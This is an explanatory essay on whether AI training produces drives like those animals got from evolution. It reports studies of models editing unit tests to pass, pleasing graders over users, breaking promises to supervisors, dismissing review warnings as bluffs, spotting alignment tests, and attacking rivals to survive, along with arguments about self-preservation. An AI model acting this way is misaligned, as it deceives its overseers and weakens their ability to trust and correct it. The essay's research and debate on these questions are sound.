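The closest result to an animal-like drive came from a maze in which an agent collected more keys than it could use. Opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. At test time there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though the extra keys were useless and fetching them delayed the reward.

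The agent had no way to learn during the test that spare keys were worthless, so its behaviour could be an outdated habit as easily as a desire for keys in themselves. This weakens the comparison with hoarding money. Most of these agents learned one proxy in place of the intended goal, and more varied training made that proxy less likely. They did not build up a collection of drives as training went on.

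### Pleasing, cheating and persisting

Language models, by contrast, are first trained to predict a vast amount of text, most of it written by people. Developers then fine-tune them on examples of good answers and usually apply reinforcement learning last. The reward may come from people's ratings, a network that predicts such ratings, or automatic checks such as unit tests (short programs that test whether code works).

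Each kind of reward encourages a different proxy. If raters like answers that agree with them, training can produce sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. A model scored on unit tests can sometimes pass by editing the tests, which is a form of reward hacking, or earning a high score without doing the intended task. Almost any reward for finishing a task also rewards not giving up, so persistence is another possible proxy.

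Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026, reports that agents cheated on ordinary tasks in 0.8% to 62.8% of runs, depending on the model. Current training therefore does not always produce a strong tendency to cheat, although the figures cannot show whether the models with low rates never acquired the tendency or later training suppressed it.

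The AI company Anthropic judged in September 2026 that its models had pursued some test tasks recklessly, meaning that they kept trying to solve a task even when this could cause harm. It found no concealment in those cases and no goals beyond the assigned task. This fits a strong tendency to finish what the model has started, but does not support the idea that the models had also acquired independent aims such as survival or power.

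A coding model might skip difficult tests because it has learned that particular trick, or because it would do almost anything to satisfy whatever is grading it. Only the second, broader tendency would count as a drive, and a cheating rate or a record of reckless persistence doesn't show which of the two a model has.

### Measuring the wish to satisfy a grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to test for the broader tendency. They changed what a model had learned about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, and observed whether its behaviour changed to match. One version of the test worked as follows:

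1. They chose two equally good ways of writing code, such as single and double quotation marks.
2. A language model wrote thousands of articles, memos and other documents about a world in which the grader prefers single quotation marks and users prefer double ones.
3. They trained one copy of the model under study on these documents, and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
4. Both copies then did coding tasks, and the researchers compared how often each used single quotation marks.

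The documents had to cover both sides. If they had mentioned only the grader, a model that wanted to help users might have inferred that users shared the grader's taste. The score is

Δ = logit R₁ − logit R₂, where logit R = ln(R / (1 − R))

R₁ is the rate of single quotation marks when the grader prefers them, and R₂ is the rate when users prefer them. A positive Δ means the model tends to follow the grader's preference over the users'.

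To check the method, Højmark and colleagues made three sycophantic versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They fine-tuned one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right target for the grader and leadership versions on all four sets of coding tasks. The user version sided with users over the grader on short Python tasks but leaned slightly towards the grader on the other three sets. The researchers think its training was weaker and had to overcome the original model's preference for the grader. The experiment shows that a model can learn to please someone and carry this over to new tasks. But the three versions learned it from selected examples, so the experiment is not evidence that sycophancy emerges from a reward.

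The AI safety organisation Redwood Research had used reinforcement learning to reward two other models for code that passed unit tests, and both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. In the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style on short Python tasks was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original. In Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the models seem to have learned something more general than that trick. The effect was much larger in gpt-oss-120b, and Redwood's researchers had already noticed that this model was quicker to start seeking reward.

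### One training run at four points

If long training creates drives, they should appear or grow during a single run. Højmark and colleagues tested this on four checkpoints (copies of the same network saved at successive stages) from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run was designed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, each on a different set of documents. The sets covered three coding habits and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law.

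The model's tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 sets of tasks, rose from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whichever of the three other authorities opposed the grader. The balance among those three changed much less, so the late model had not simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences.

A further experiment tested honesty instead of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

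| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

On the log-odds scale, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it learned anything from the documents, so the striking change was that it became mostly honest after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify records, showed a similar pattern.

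This is the most direct evidence so far that longer training on a reward can strengthen a general tendency that nobody asked for. But it comes from one run, and mostly from short programming tasks. The increase was clear on short Python tasks and on the promise test but mixed on two other sets. Højmark and colleagues concluded that the rise could not be explained by later checkpoints absorbing the documents better, or by the other alternatives they examined. When they instead put the grader's preferences directly in the prompt, the early and late checkpoints both acted to suit the grader in about 40% of cases. However, the researchers preferred to teach the preferences through documents because models sometimes recognise such prompts as tests.

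Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya had already studied the reasoning that the model wrote out during the same run. In March 2026 they reported on OpenAI's alignment research blog that the model came to write more about rewards, graders and oversight, even in tests where its reasoning did not get longer. In alignment tests, the share of cases in which it wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Yet in one of those tests, which gave the model a reason to lie to a safety board about its answers to a survey, the rate of misaligned actions showed no significant net change.

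Such reasoning can also be hard to deter. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, the late checkpoint sometimes gamed its task even when warned that a person would review its answer. It often reasoned that the warning was a bluff.

Training after the run changed some of this. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the late checkpoint with OpenAI's released o3. In the test with falsified records, written reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% of cases to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In an impossible coding task, the reasoning fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. The later training may have improved the model's motives in situations like the first test, or taught it not to write its reasoning down.

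Not every kind of training on preferences changes a model's values much. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed Llama 3 and Qwen3 models through fine-tuning on example answers and then training on pairs of better and worse answers. At each checkpoint they asked questions on topics such as immigration and classified the answers as supporting, neutral or opposed. Fine-tuning on real conversations with a chatbot raised one Llama model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and the change was nearly complete after 9% of that stage. The later training on preferences usually changed the answers much less.

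Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the standard datasets, in which the better and worse answers tend to express almost the same values. When they built pairs of answers that clearly differed in values, the same kind of training could shift the values the model expressed. The coin example is similar, because training cannot favor one of two tendencies if both always earn the same reward. Opinions on immigration are not drives, but the result gives a reason to doubt that more training must keep adding motives, since what training adds depends on which differences affect the reward.

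In the o3 run, the tendency that grew was closely tied to the score itself. No animal evolved a comparable concern for its number of descendants. This partly fits the view that long training brings an agent closer to its base objective instead of giving it many substitute motives. But Højmark and colleagues did not measure whether other motives faded, and their test cannot show whether the model valued the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

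### Survival in a simulated world

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) looked for a more familiar drive, survival. They put language models in a 30-by-30 grid world modelled on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation of creatures competing for food. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, gained 50 from an energy source, and died if it ran out. It could also share energy, kill others to take theirs, or use 150 units to reproduce. The prompt listed these rules but contained no instruction to survive.

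When energy was plentiful, agents gathered it and reproduced. In a harsher test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no energy source. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked in half. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked, and it shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. GPT-4.1 neither attacked nor shared.

In another test, agents had instructions to fetch treasure from the north. When the path was safe, seven of the eight models always complied. When the path crossed poison that would soon kill them, compliance fell to 33.3% for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time.

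The percentages are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests that each condition had only six trials. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of its six trials. Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" reduced that to one (16.7%). A robust drive to survive should depend less on a single sentence, although Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked half the time with or without it.

The prompt may also have encouraged dramatic behaviour. It told agents that they would "die", offered them the option to "attack and kill", listed their descendants and asked for their "thoughts and feelings". Masumori and Ikegami saw similar tendencies when they used milder words for attacking, but they kept the rest of the scenario. Refusing to cross the poison is also ambiguous, because an agent might expect to die before reaching the treasure and so avoid death in order to complete its task.

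Most importantly, nobody trained these models in the grid world, so the experiment could not show a drive developing there. It showed tendencies the models already had. Masumori and Ikegami attribute these to the human writing the models were trained on, which is full of reasoning about how to stay alive.

### Human motives or trained ones?

A language model that begs for its life may have acquired a fear of death, or it may be imitating stories in which characters beg for their lives. Flattery and ambition are uncertain evidence for the same reason. Both are common in human writing, so a model can reproduce them even if no reward favoured them.

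This matters for the comparison with animals, whose drives evolved without any such text. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith points out that natural selection could not have made people directly want inclusive fitness, since they had no such concept until recently. A language model learns concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before most of the training that shapes its behaviour, so those concepts can become part of its motives. Carlsmith also notes that when current models deceive people or resist shutdown, they mostly seem to be pursuing a recognisable goal, such as finishing the task, or playing one of several human-like characters. Some of these cases could instead come from an acquired drive for power or survival.

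Human writing about AI complicates the question further. Kokotajlo cites an experiment in which training a model on documents about reward hacking made it more inclined to hack rewards. A model could therefore learn from its training data that AIs try to please their graders, and then behave the same way.

The checkpoint results are harder to explain as imitation of text. All four o3 checkpoints came from the same run, so the text the network was trained on before the run cannot by itself explain why the late checkpoints sided with the grader more. Reinforcement learning might still have strengthened a character the model had first learned from text. The agents that collected useless keys were never trained on text, so they could not have been imitating it, but they were too simple to show whether they wanted the keys for their own sake.

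An experiment could separate the two sources by training two identical copies of a language model on the same tasks in a simulated world. Energy and grey tiles would both help the first copy finish tasks, perhaps because each could open doors, but would have no effect for the second. The reward would depend only on finished tasks. The researchers would then stop training and move both copies to a new world, where the copies could discover that energy and tiles were useless and took effort to collect. Energy has obvious associations with survival in human writing, but grey tiles have almost none.

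| What the copies keep collecting in the new world | Most likely source |
|---|---|
| Both collect energy equally, and neither collects tiles | Human writing |
| Only the first collects energy, and it also collects tiles | Reward |
| Only the first collects energy, and neither collects tiles | Reward strengthening a motive from human writing |

If both copies stopped collecting as soon as they found it was useless, neither would have acquired a terminal goal of that kind. Repeating the test at successive checkpoints, with more kinds of useful objects in the training world, would show whether longer training adds new drives or only strengthens the first ones.

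## Is training a network enough like natural selection for the comparison to hold?

There are too few experiments on trained networks to show whether long training adds drives, so much of the case for expecting them depends on the comparison with evolution. The comparison has some mathematical support, because under certain assumptions natural selection and gradient descent follow nearly the same equation. Critics reply that the equation leaves out the features of evolution that gave animals their drives.

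### How selection moves an average

The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it for organisms that reproduce and mutate. With w for fitness, here the number of offspring, and z for the trait, it is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E[w(z′ − z)] / w̄

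A bar and E both mark an average over the population, and z′ is the average trait among an individual's offspring. The first term is the effect of selection. Its covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second term covers any differences between parents and offspring, such as those caused by mutations.

Suppose half the squirrels in a wood hide 10 nuts a day and leave one offspring each, while the other half hide 20 and leave three. For simplicity, each young squirrel has one parent. The squirrels hide 15 nuts and leave two offspring on average, and the covariance between nuts hidden and number of offspring is 5. Selection therefore raises the average by 5 divided by 2, or 2.5 nuts. If mutations make the young hide one nut fewer than their parents on average, the net rise is 1.5.

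The trait can also be fitness itself. Without mutation, the equation then becomes a version of Fisher's fundamental theorem, in which average fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the average. For the squirrels, that is a rise of 0.5. Mutation can cancel such gains. In a model that Harris describes, fitness forms smooth peaks over a space of possible genotypes, and mutation keeps making some offspring of a population on a narrow peak less fit. With two genetic dimensions, a peak of height 10 that is only as wide as a typical mutation supports a long-run growth rate of about 3.8. A peak half as high but ten times as wide supports about 4.5, so the population on the lower peak grows faster, an effect biologists call "survival of the flattest".

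The Price equation is true by definition, which limits what it can predict. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012), by the biologist Steven Frank, notes that the equation's most abstract form lacks the information needed to follow a population through several rounds of selection. Long-term predictions require further assumptions about fitness and heredity.

Lande's equation, from the 1970s, adds some. Vanchurin (2026), in *Geometric framework for biological evolution*, derives it from the Price equation in three steps:

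1. Offspring resemble their parents on average, so the second term disappears.
2. The variation is small, so fitness is close to a straight line across the population.
3. The covariance is then the slope of that line times the variance of the trait. Dividing the slope by average fitness gives the slope of the logarithm of fitness.

For one trait, the result is

Δz̄ ≈ Var(z) × d(ln w)/dz

For the squirrels, the variance is 25 and log fitness rises by 0.1 per nut at the average, so the average again rises by 2.5 nuts. Selection can move a trait only as far as the heritable variation allows. If half of the squirrels hid 14 nuts and the other half 16, and fitness followed the same line, the variance would be 1 and the average would rise by only 0.1 nuts.

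With several traits, the equation becomes Δz̄ ≈ G∇ln w, where G is a table of the traits' variances and covariances. If squirrels that hide more nuts also tend to inherit more boldness, selection for hiding nuts will make the population bolder, even if boldness doesn't help squirrels survive.

### The same step in a neural network

Gradient descent changes a network's parameters by θ ← θ − η∇L(θ). Vanchurin treats the loss L as negative log fitness, so gradient descent and natural selection both climb the gradient of log fitness. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, calls Lande's equation "literally gradient ascent". The step size η replaces G in that equation, but engineers choose η, while a population's history determines G.

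Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, fits both processes into one formula:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here f is the push from the slope of performance, M rescales that push, b covers other systematic changes such as momentum from earlier steps, and ξ is noise. Many other methods also fit the formula. One is the Kalman filter, which can estimate an aircraft's position from noisy readings, and nobody expects it to develop drives such as hunger. Frank describes the law as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. Fitting the same formula is therefore weak evidence that two processes will produce similar motives.

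*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) establishes a closer link between evolution and training. It considers a network whose connections change at random, with a rule that accepts or rejects each change according to its effect on the loss. The rule accepts more changes that lower the loss than changes that raise it, so the accepted changes lower the loss on average. Whitelam and colleagues proved that, in the limit of very small changes, this process is gradient descent with random noise added, and that the noise averages out over many independent runs. Their simulations showed the same correspondence with larger changes, in both shallow and deep networks.

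Grimmer objects that Whitelam and colleagues took their acceptance rule from physics, so we can learn little about living populations from their result. *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (2023), by Kucharavy and colleagues, starts from a population genetics model and reaches a similar equivalence. It also relates survival of the flattest to flat minima, which are regions where small changes to a network's parameters barely affect the loss.

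Grimmer proves that ordinary gradient descent and several more elaborate methods faithfully simulate the evolution of organisms that reproduce asexually and have continuously varying genes, provided the programmer adds the right amount of random drift. That amount is the variance that mutation introduces, minus any growth in the simulated group's variance. Adam, a widely used method that adapts the step size for each parameter, is a faithful simulation only if its momentum is modified.

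These proofs rely on simplifications, and real evolution differs from ordinary training in several ways.

| | Natural selection | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The mix of genes in a population | The parameters of one network |
| Source of changes | Random mutation and recombination | A calculated slope for every parameter |
| Feedback | Which individuals leave descendants | Error or reward on many examples |
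| Score | Shifts with climate, rivals and the population itself | Usually set by developers |

*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) calls gradient descent a form of cumulative selection but not natural selection, because the gradient biases the variation toward improvement. That bias makes training much faster, but both processes still make small changes to what already exists and strengthen whatever improves the score now. That property produced proxies in animals. An urge to hide nuts could spread among squirrels that didn't understand winter, and a tendency to move right could grow in a game-playing agent before it could reliably detect coins.

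Training a single network involves nothing like recombination, the mixing of two parents' genes. *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection* (2019) describes how mutation and recombination together supply new variants for selection. But drive-like tendencies do not seem to depend on recombination, since Bejjani and colleagues' simulated agents each had a single parent and still evolved to return to water.

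The comparison would weaken if AI systems designed their own successors. Harris points out that such a successor might have little in common with its parent, whereas Lande's equation and gradient descent both describe small steps.

### Two levels of learning

Quintin Pope (2023) objects to the comparison in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, arguing that evolution worked on two levels while AI training usually works on one. (The "sharp left turn" is a feared jump in AI abilities after which safety measures would no longer work.) An animal's brain learns throughout its life, and what it learned disappears when the animal dies, apart from anything it passed on through culture. Selection then slightly changes the mix of genes. Assuming a cautious two updates per second, Pope estimates that a human brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution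 takes one step.

Evolution could shape the brain's learning rules and reward circuits, but not the finished mind. Those circuits respond to things like food and pain, not to inclusive fitness, so Pope is not surprised that people who learn from them don't come to want it. AI developers, by contrast, adjust the network itself and keep the result.

Frank's mathematics supports the distinction. Evolution improves the learning process when offspring inherit only what their parents started with, but improves the response to the particular task when they inherit what their parents learned. Frank illustrates the first case with a simplified version of a simulation by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan. Each individual inherits a string of 20 ones and zeros, and only one of about a million possible strings brings success. Without learning, a string that is nearly right does no better than any other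 wrong string. If individuals can try random changes during their lives, those that start closer to the target are more likely to find it and so leave more offspring. The offspring inherit the original string without those changes, so evolution produces better starting points for learning.

An inborn reward for food is also a good starting point for learning, but ordinary reinforcement learning has no outer process that could evolve one. Some AI methods do have both an outer and an inner level. Model-agnostic meta-learning, for example, trains a set of starting parameters and discards the later updates. Pope notes that it used only 10 to 40 times more computation on the inner level than on the outer level, and that later researchers got similar performance with almost no inner-level computation.

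Pope's objection therefore rules out the main route by which animals seem to have acquired their drives, at least for ordinary training, but it leaves other routes open. Floreano and Mondada's robot evolved a tendency to recharge even though it learned nothing during its life and selection shaped its controller directly. The maze agents that collected useless keys acquired that habit through one level of gradient descent.

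Pope thinks learning within a human lifetime is a better comparison, though still not a very informative one. This comparison gives mixed support to the idea that drives would emerge. People learn to value money and reputation although no gene specifies either, so learning from reward can add new wants. But a human brain starts with many kinds of reward, so we can't tell from human learning what a mind would learn from only one.

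### A target that moves

Another objection is that fitness was never a target in the way a training score is. Fitness measures how well a variant reproduces in particular conditions, so saying that selection favours fitness only means that it favours whatever spreads. The traits that spread change with the conditions. Selection favours long fur in a cold place and short fur in a warm one. It can favour bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote or, in other conditions, bacteria that save energy by making neither.

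*The Standard Analogy* is a dialogue by Zack M. Davis between an optimist and a pessimist about AI. The optimist remarks that, by the usual standard, a farmer who breeds cows for milk is breeding them for fitness, because the cows that give more milk are the ones that reproduce. It seems more natural to say that the farmer selects for milk. By the same reasoning, we should say that nature selected people for finding mates, gathering food, making allies and avoiding disease, and human drives match that list fairly well.

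Defenders of the comparison reply that the behavior rewarded in training changes too. When a Go program learns by playing against copies of itself, a trick that beats early versions stops working once later versions can defend against it. The program is still rewarded for winning, just as animals in a changing climate still benefit from reproducing. Critics answer that the rules for winning at Go stay the same, whereas a trait that natural selection once favored can later be selected against.

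One could describe these reversals as a single, more complicated target, such as "long fur if it is cold, short fur otherwise", and animals do evolve conditional traits. But a rule for every circumstance would be enormously long, and genes decay when selection no longer maintains them. A brain also uses energy, so a simple animal with a few reliable drives can do better than one able to work out how best to reproduce.

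If varied circumstances produced animals' varied drives, then the variety of training matters more than its length. In this respect, a language model trained on thousands of kinds of task, each with its own test, is more like an animal than a maze agent that always looks for cheese is. But the behavioural selection model suggests that variety may instead favour one general motive over a collection of narrow ones.

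### Developers can choose and correct

Natural selection has no developer to notice when it produces the wrong motive. The philosopher William MacAskill emphasises this difference in criticising Yudkowsky and Soares. Developers can observe an AI in many environments, including ones designed to provoke bad behaviour. They can also adjust its mind in finer detail than evolution could, partly inspect its internal workings, and train against a desire for power, which evolution often rewarded.

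Developers can also give much more feedback than natural selection does. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* observes that selection depends only on which genes spread, so many different sets of drives could have met that criterion. Developers can show a network billions of examples of the output they want, which leaves far fewer possibilities. In Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun experiments, for example, moving the coin in only 2% of the training levels made the agents much more likely to pursue it.

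Defenders of the comparison reply that developers can correct only what they can detect. A tiger's bright orange coat is conspicuous to humans, but deer distinguish orange from green poorly, so tigers face little selection pressure to be another colour. Similarly, training could leave a motive untouched if no test reveals it. Some motives might become visible only after an AI has thought about its goals for a long time, or has options that developers cannot safely give it in a test.

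The likelihood of such hidden motives depends partly on what is easy for networks to learn. Davis's optimist argues that networks are biased towards simple solutions, so we shouldn't expect arbitrary oddities just because many odd networks would pass the tests. That is a reasonable answer to an argument that only counts the possible networks. But a simple solution can still be a proxy for the intended goal. For example, "move right" is probably simpler than "find the coin".

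Training after the long o3 run almost eliminated misaligned actions in a test with falsified records, but it hardly changed the model's reasoning about oversight in an impossible coding task. Developers can therefore remove some tendencies, but they may not know which ones remain.

### Which came first, drives or concepts?

People had appetites and attachments long before W. D. Hamilton worked out the theory of inclusive fitness in 1964. Language models develop in the opposite order. Carlsmith notes that they learn concepts such as helpfulness before most of the training that shapes their behaviour.

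One of the main reasons evolution produced proxies is that genes could build in a taste for sugar more easily than a wish for nutrition. A language model may already have a representation of "what the user needs", and training can strengthen its influence on behaviour, which would remove this reason for proxies.

Developers often limit how far reinforcement learning can move a model away from what it learned from text. A common method is to maximise

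average reward − β × KL(π‖π₀)

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the average of ln(π/π₀) over the new model's answers. If training made a model certain to give an answer that it previously gave one time in a million, the penalty would be ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8, times β. The method therefore favours behaviour that the model already showed fairly often. Davis's optimist finds this reassuring when a little reinforcement learning steers abilities that came mostly from text, but would worry more if the main abilities came from reinforcement learning itself.

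A language model can understand a concept without wanting what it describes. Like a biologist, it can define inclusive fitness without caring about it. Learning concepts first also makes other motives possible. A model that understands what a grader is can learn to please one, which may be why concern for the grader could grow during the o3 run.

The objection therefore applies much more to language models than to agents that learn from reward alone. An agent that starts with random connections and learns to navigate a maze must act before it understands much, as early animals did. A language model gains much of its understanding before it is trained to act. This makes the developers' intention easier to learn, but it does not guarantee that training will select that intention over other goals that score as well.

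### What contraception shows

The best-known example from evolution is contraception. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that selection for reproduction gave people a desire for sex, among other things, and that once people understood reproduction, they invented ways to have sex without it. People also invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. Someone who knew only that selection favoured reproduction would have had trouble predicting either invention. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the link between an AI's training and its eventual preferences to be similarly complicated.

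On this account, people's sex drive stayed the same when they invented contraception, but they could now satisfy it without having children. A more capable AI might likewise find ways to satisfy its drives that were not available during training and that its developers would not want.

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell disputes the example. Cannell argues that humans are a spectacular success by evolution's measure, with more than ten thousand times the population of a typical great ape species. If intelligence tended to make animals stop reproducing, one might expect to find the ruins of earlier intelligent species that died out. Cannell adds that some people consciously care about having descendants, as noble families did when they talked of bloodlines, and that forms of contraception have existed for at least 5,000 years without stopping population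 growth.

Commenters replied that selection within a species favours genes that increase their share relative to other genes, not large populations as such. Suppose carriers of a gene leave 10% more offspring than non-carriers, but the gene also harms everyone, reducing each individual's offspring by 20% once all carry it. The gene keeps spreading because its carriers always leave more offspring than non-carriers. Once everyone carries it, each individual leaves 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 times as many offspring as before, so a previously stable population shrinks by 12% a generation.

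Cannell answered that a gene like this can fail in the long run by destroying its own species, and that selection also acts on larger groups. The commenters thought selection between groups was far weaker. Their account of selection within a species is more accurate, and it implies that the size of the human population is a poor measure of what that selection favoured. But Cannell could still be right that human drives have served reproduction well so far. Selection also continues, so if people who strongly want children have more of them, and that desire is heritable, it will become more common.

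Pope questions whether contraception is an example of a trained mind entering a new environment. A person born today learned their wants in modern surroundings, not among hunter-gatherers, so Pope calls ancient and modern humans different "training runs". However, both inherited similar reward circuits that selection had shaped, such as those behind the liking for sugar. The example therefore shows what can happen when an old reward system operates in a new environment, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when a finished network encounters one.

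Human drives are enough to show that a process can select for one thing and produce creatures that want others. They give much less support to the claim that an AI's goals would be unrecognisable, because people still enjoy most of what their ancestors enjoyed, and many still want children. Davis's optimist thinks that aliens who studied early humans could have predicted that later humans would care about sex, sugar and fun rather than gene frequencies.

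Cannell's case is compatible with the idea that one criterion can produce many drives. Cannell suggests that evolution gave people several layers of motivation because a brain that consciously pursued only inclusive fitness would probably have done badly. This is close to the formal argument that a limited agent can serve one objective better by having several drives. Both sides of the disagreement about contraception accept that people have these drives, but they disagree about how well the drives serve reproduction.

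### Dogs, hens and selective breeding

Some critics think selective breeding is a better model for AI training than natural selection. Breeders choose the environment and decide which animals reproduce, just as AI developers choose training tasks and, at least for now, which systems to copy. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considers natural selection a fairly weak analogy for this reason. He imagines breeding humans to be friendly and corrigible, meaning ready to accept correction, and thinks they would quite likely keep those traits across the range of current human behaviour. He thinks that if the smartest people who were still friendly carefully supervised the process, it might break down only at abilities far beyond those of humans today.

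Dogs are some evidence for this. Over thousands of years of living with people, they became much friendlier to humans than wolves are, and breeders later produced lines for herding, guarding and company. Breeders who wanted friendly dogs usually got them. But no dog has come close to its breeder in intelligence, so we can learn little from dogs about what happens when the animal can understand and resist the selection.

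Breeding has also had unintended results. The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* mentions an experiment that selected insects for small subpopulations. The experimenters might have expected the insects to limit their breeding, but the insects ate one another's larvae. In another case, breeders chose the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop and got aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay less. The breeders counted only eggs, so a hen could rank higher either by laying more or by bullying the others.

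The hens show that selection on a simple score can strengthen an unintended drive, but not that it can create one, because hens could already be aggressive. Davis's optimist remarks that breeding works with traits animals already have and is too slow to build complex new ones. Breeding is therefore a better model for training a language model, which has already learned many human motives from text, than for training an agent from scratch.

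It is less clear whether dog breeding is a reassuring model. The optimist blames its failures on breeders who hadn't thought carefully about what they were selecting for. Defenders of Yudkowsky and Soares reply that even experienced breeders produced bulldogs and pugs with breathing problems, and that those breeders at least started from a familiar animal. Developers understand the inside of a network far less than breeders understand dogs, though they can test and adjust a network far more often.

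### Differences that affect whether drives form

Pope's objection bears most directly on whether drives form at all. If animals have many drives mainly because selection could evolve their reward circuits, then a network that learns from a fixed reward lacks the main process that produced those drives. Drives could still form in the network itself, as the key-collecting agents suggest, but animals would then be poor evidence of how many to expect.

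An agent that faces only one kind of problem has little use for several drives, whether mutation or gradient descent shapes it. It also matters whether concepts or drives develop first, because an agent that already understands its objective has less need for drives as simple substitutes for it. A language model may therefore need fewer new drives than an early animal did, though it starts with many motives it learned from people.

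Training uses gradients instead of mutations, but this probably affects how fast the process works more than how likely it is to produce drives. Developers' choices and corrections mainly affect which drives an AI keeps. Careful developers might remove a drive for power and leave curiosity and persistence, and the AI would still have several motives. They could also try to train away every motive except one, but so far they have no reliable way to check that this has worked.

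The examples of contraception and selective breeding are almost entirely about whether drives match what the designer intended, not whether drives emerge. A dog bred to be loyal still has as many drives as a wolf. Similarly, if training worked as well as Christiano hopes, it could produce an AI with many motives that its developers welcomed.

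## Must AI systems reproduce and compete before they want to survive?

An AI could come to protect its own existence through selection or through reasoning. In selection, people copy some AI systems and discard others, and over many rounds, systems that are hard to discard could become more common. Reasoning requires no rivals or offspring, because a single AI could work out that it will not finish its task if somebody switches it off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it has been switched off.

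Selection can make survival a terminal goal, as it seems to have done in many animals, whereas reasoning would tend to make it an instrumental one. For example, an AI that resists shutdown only because it has a report to finish should stop resisting once it has delivered the report.

### Survival as a means to an end

In a 2008 passage quoted in *The Selfish Machine*, Stephen Omohundro argued that "AIs will have a strong drive toward self-preservation" unless their designers build them otherwise. He called this and similar tendencies "basic drives". Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 but thought the word "drive" misleading, because most people file tax returns to stay out of trouble and nobody would say they have a drive to do so.

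Bostrom's version, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some intermediate goals would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Survival is one of these goals, because an agent that wants something in the future can often do more to bring it about if it still exists.

Suppose an AI wants a drug trial to succeed. It estimates a 90% chance of success if it keeps running, and 60% if its operators switch it off and finish the trial themselves. It then has a reason to avoid being switched off, unless doing so would itself lower the chance of success by 30 percentage points or more. If the operators would replace it with an identical copy, the chance is 90% either way, so it no longer has that reason. It would still have a reason to avoid being replaced by a version that did not care about the trial. Bostrom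 concludes that for software, which can duplicate itself, keeping its final goals unchanged matters in a sense more than keeping any particular copy running.

Even goal preservation has exceptions. An agent might deliberately change its goals so that others could trust its promises, or delete a part of them that was too unlikely to matter to justify the storage it used.

Bostrom states at the outset that the argument applies only to an agent with a final goal that extends some way into the future. If a program's only goal concerns its current answer, existing tomorrow does nothing to further that goal. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry objects that instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected, whereas natural selection is a proven way of making selfish creatures. This objection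 is fair against the view that intelligence alone will bring a wish to survive, but it is weaker against Bostrom's thesis, which concerns what follows once an agent has a lasting goal.

### Hendrycks's argument from competition

Selection could make AI systems hard to switch off even if they had no lasting goals. The best-known case that it will comes from Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) starts from the premises that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and that it may become a dominant force in AI development. If both are true, the most influential AIs will probably be selfish.

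To support the second premise, Hendrycks argues that AIs meet Lewontin's three conditions. AIs vary because companies adapt them to different tasks and give them different rules. New AIs resemble earlier ones because developers reuse code, data and designs. This counts as heredity even if no AI produces offspring, since the Price equation requires only some similarity between generations. And AIs differ in fitness because people adopt and imitate some of them more than others.

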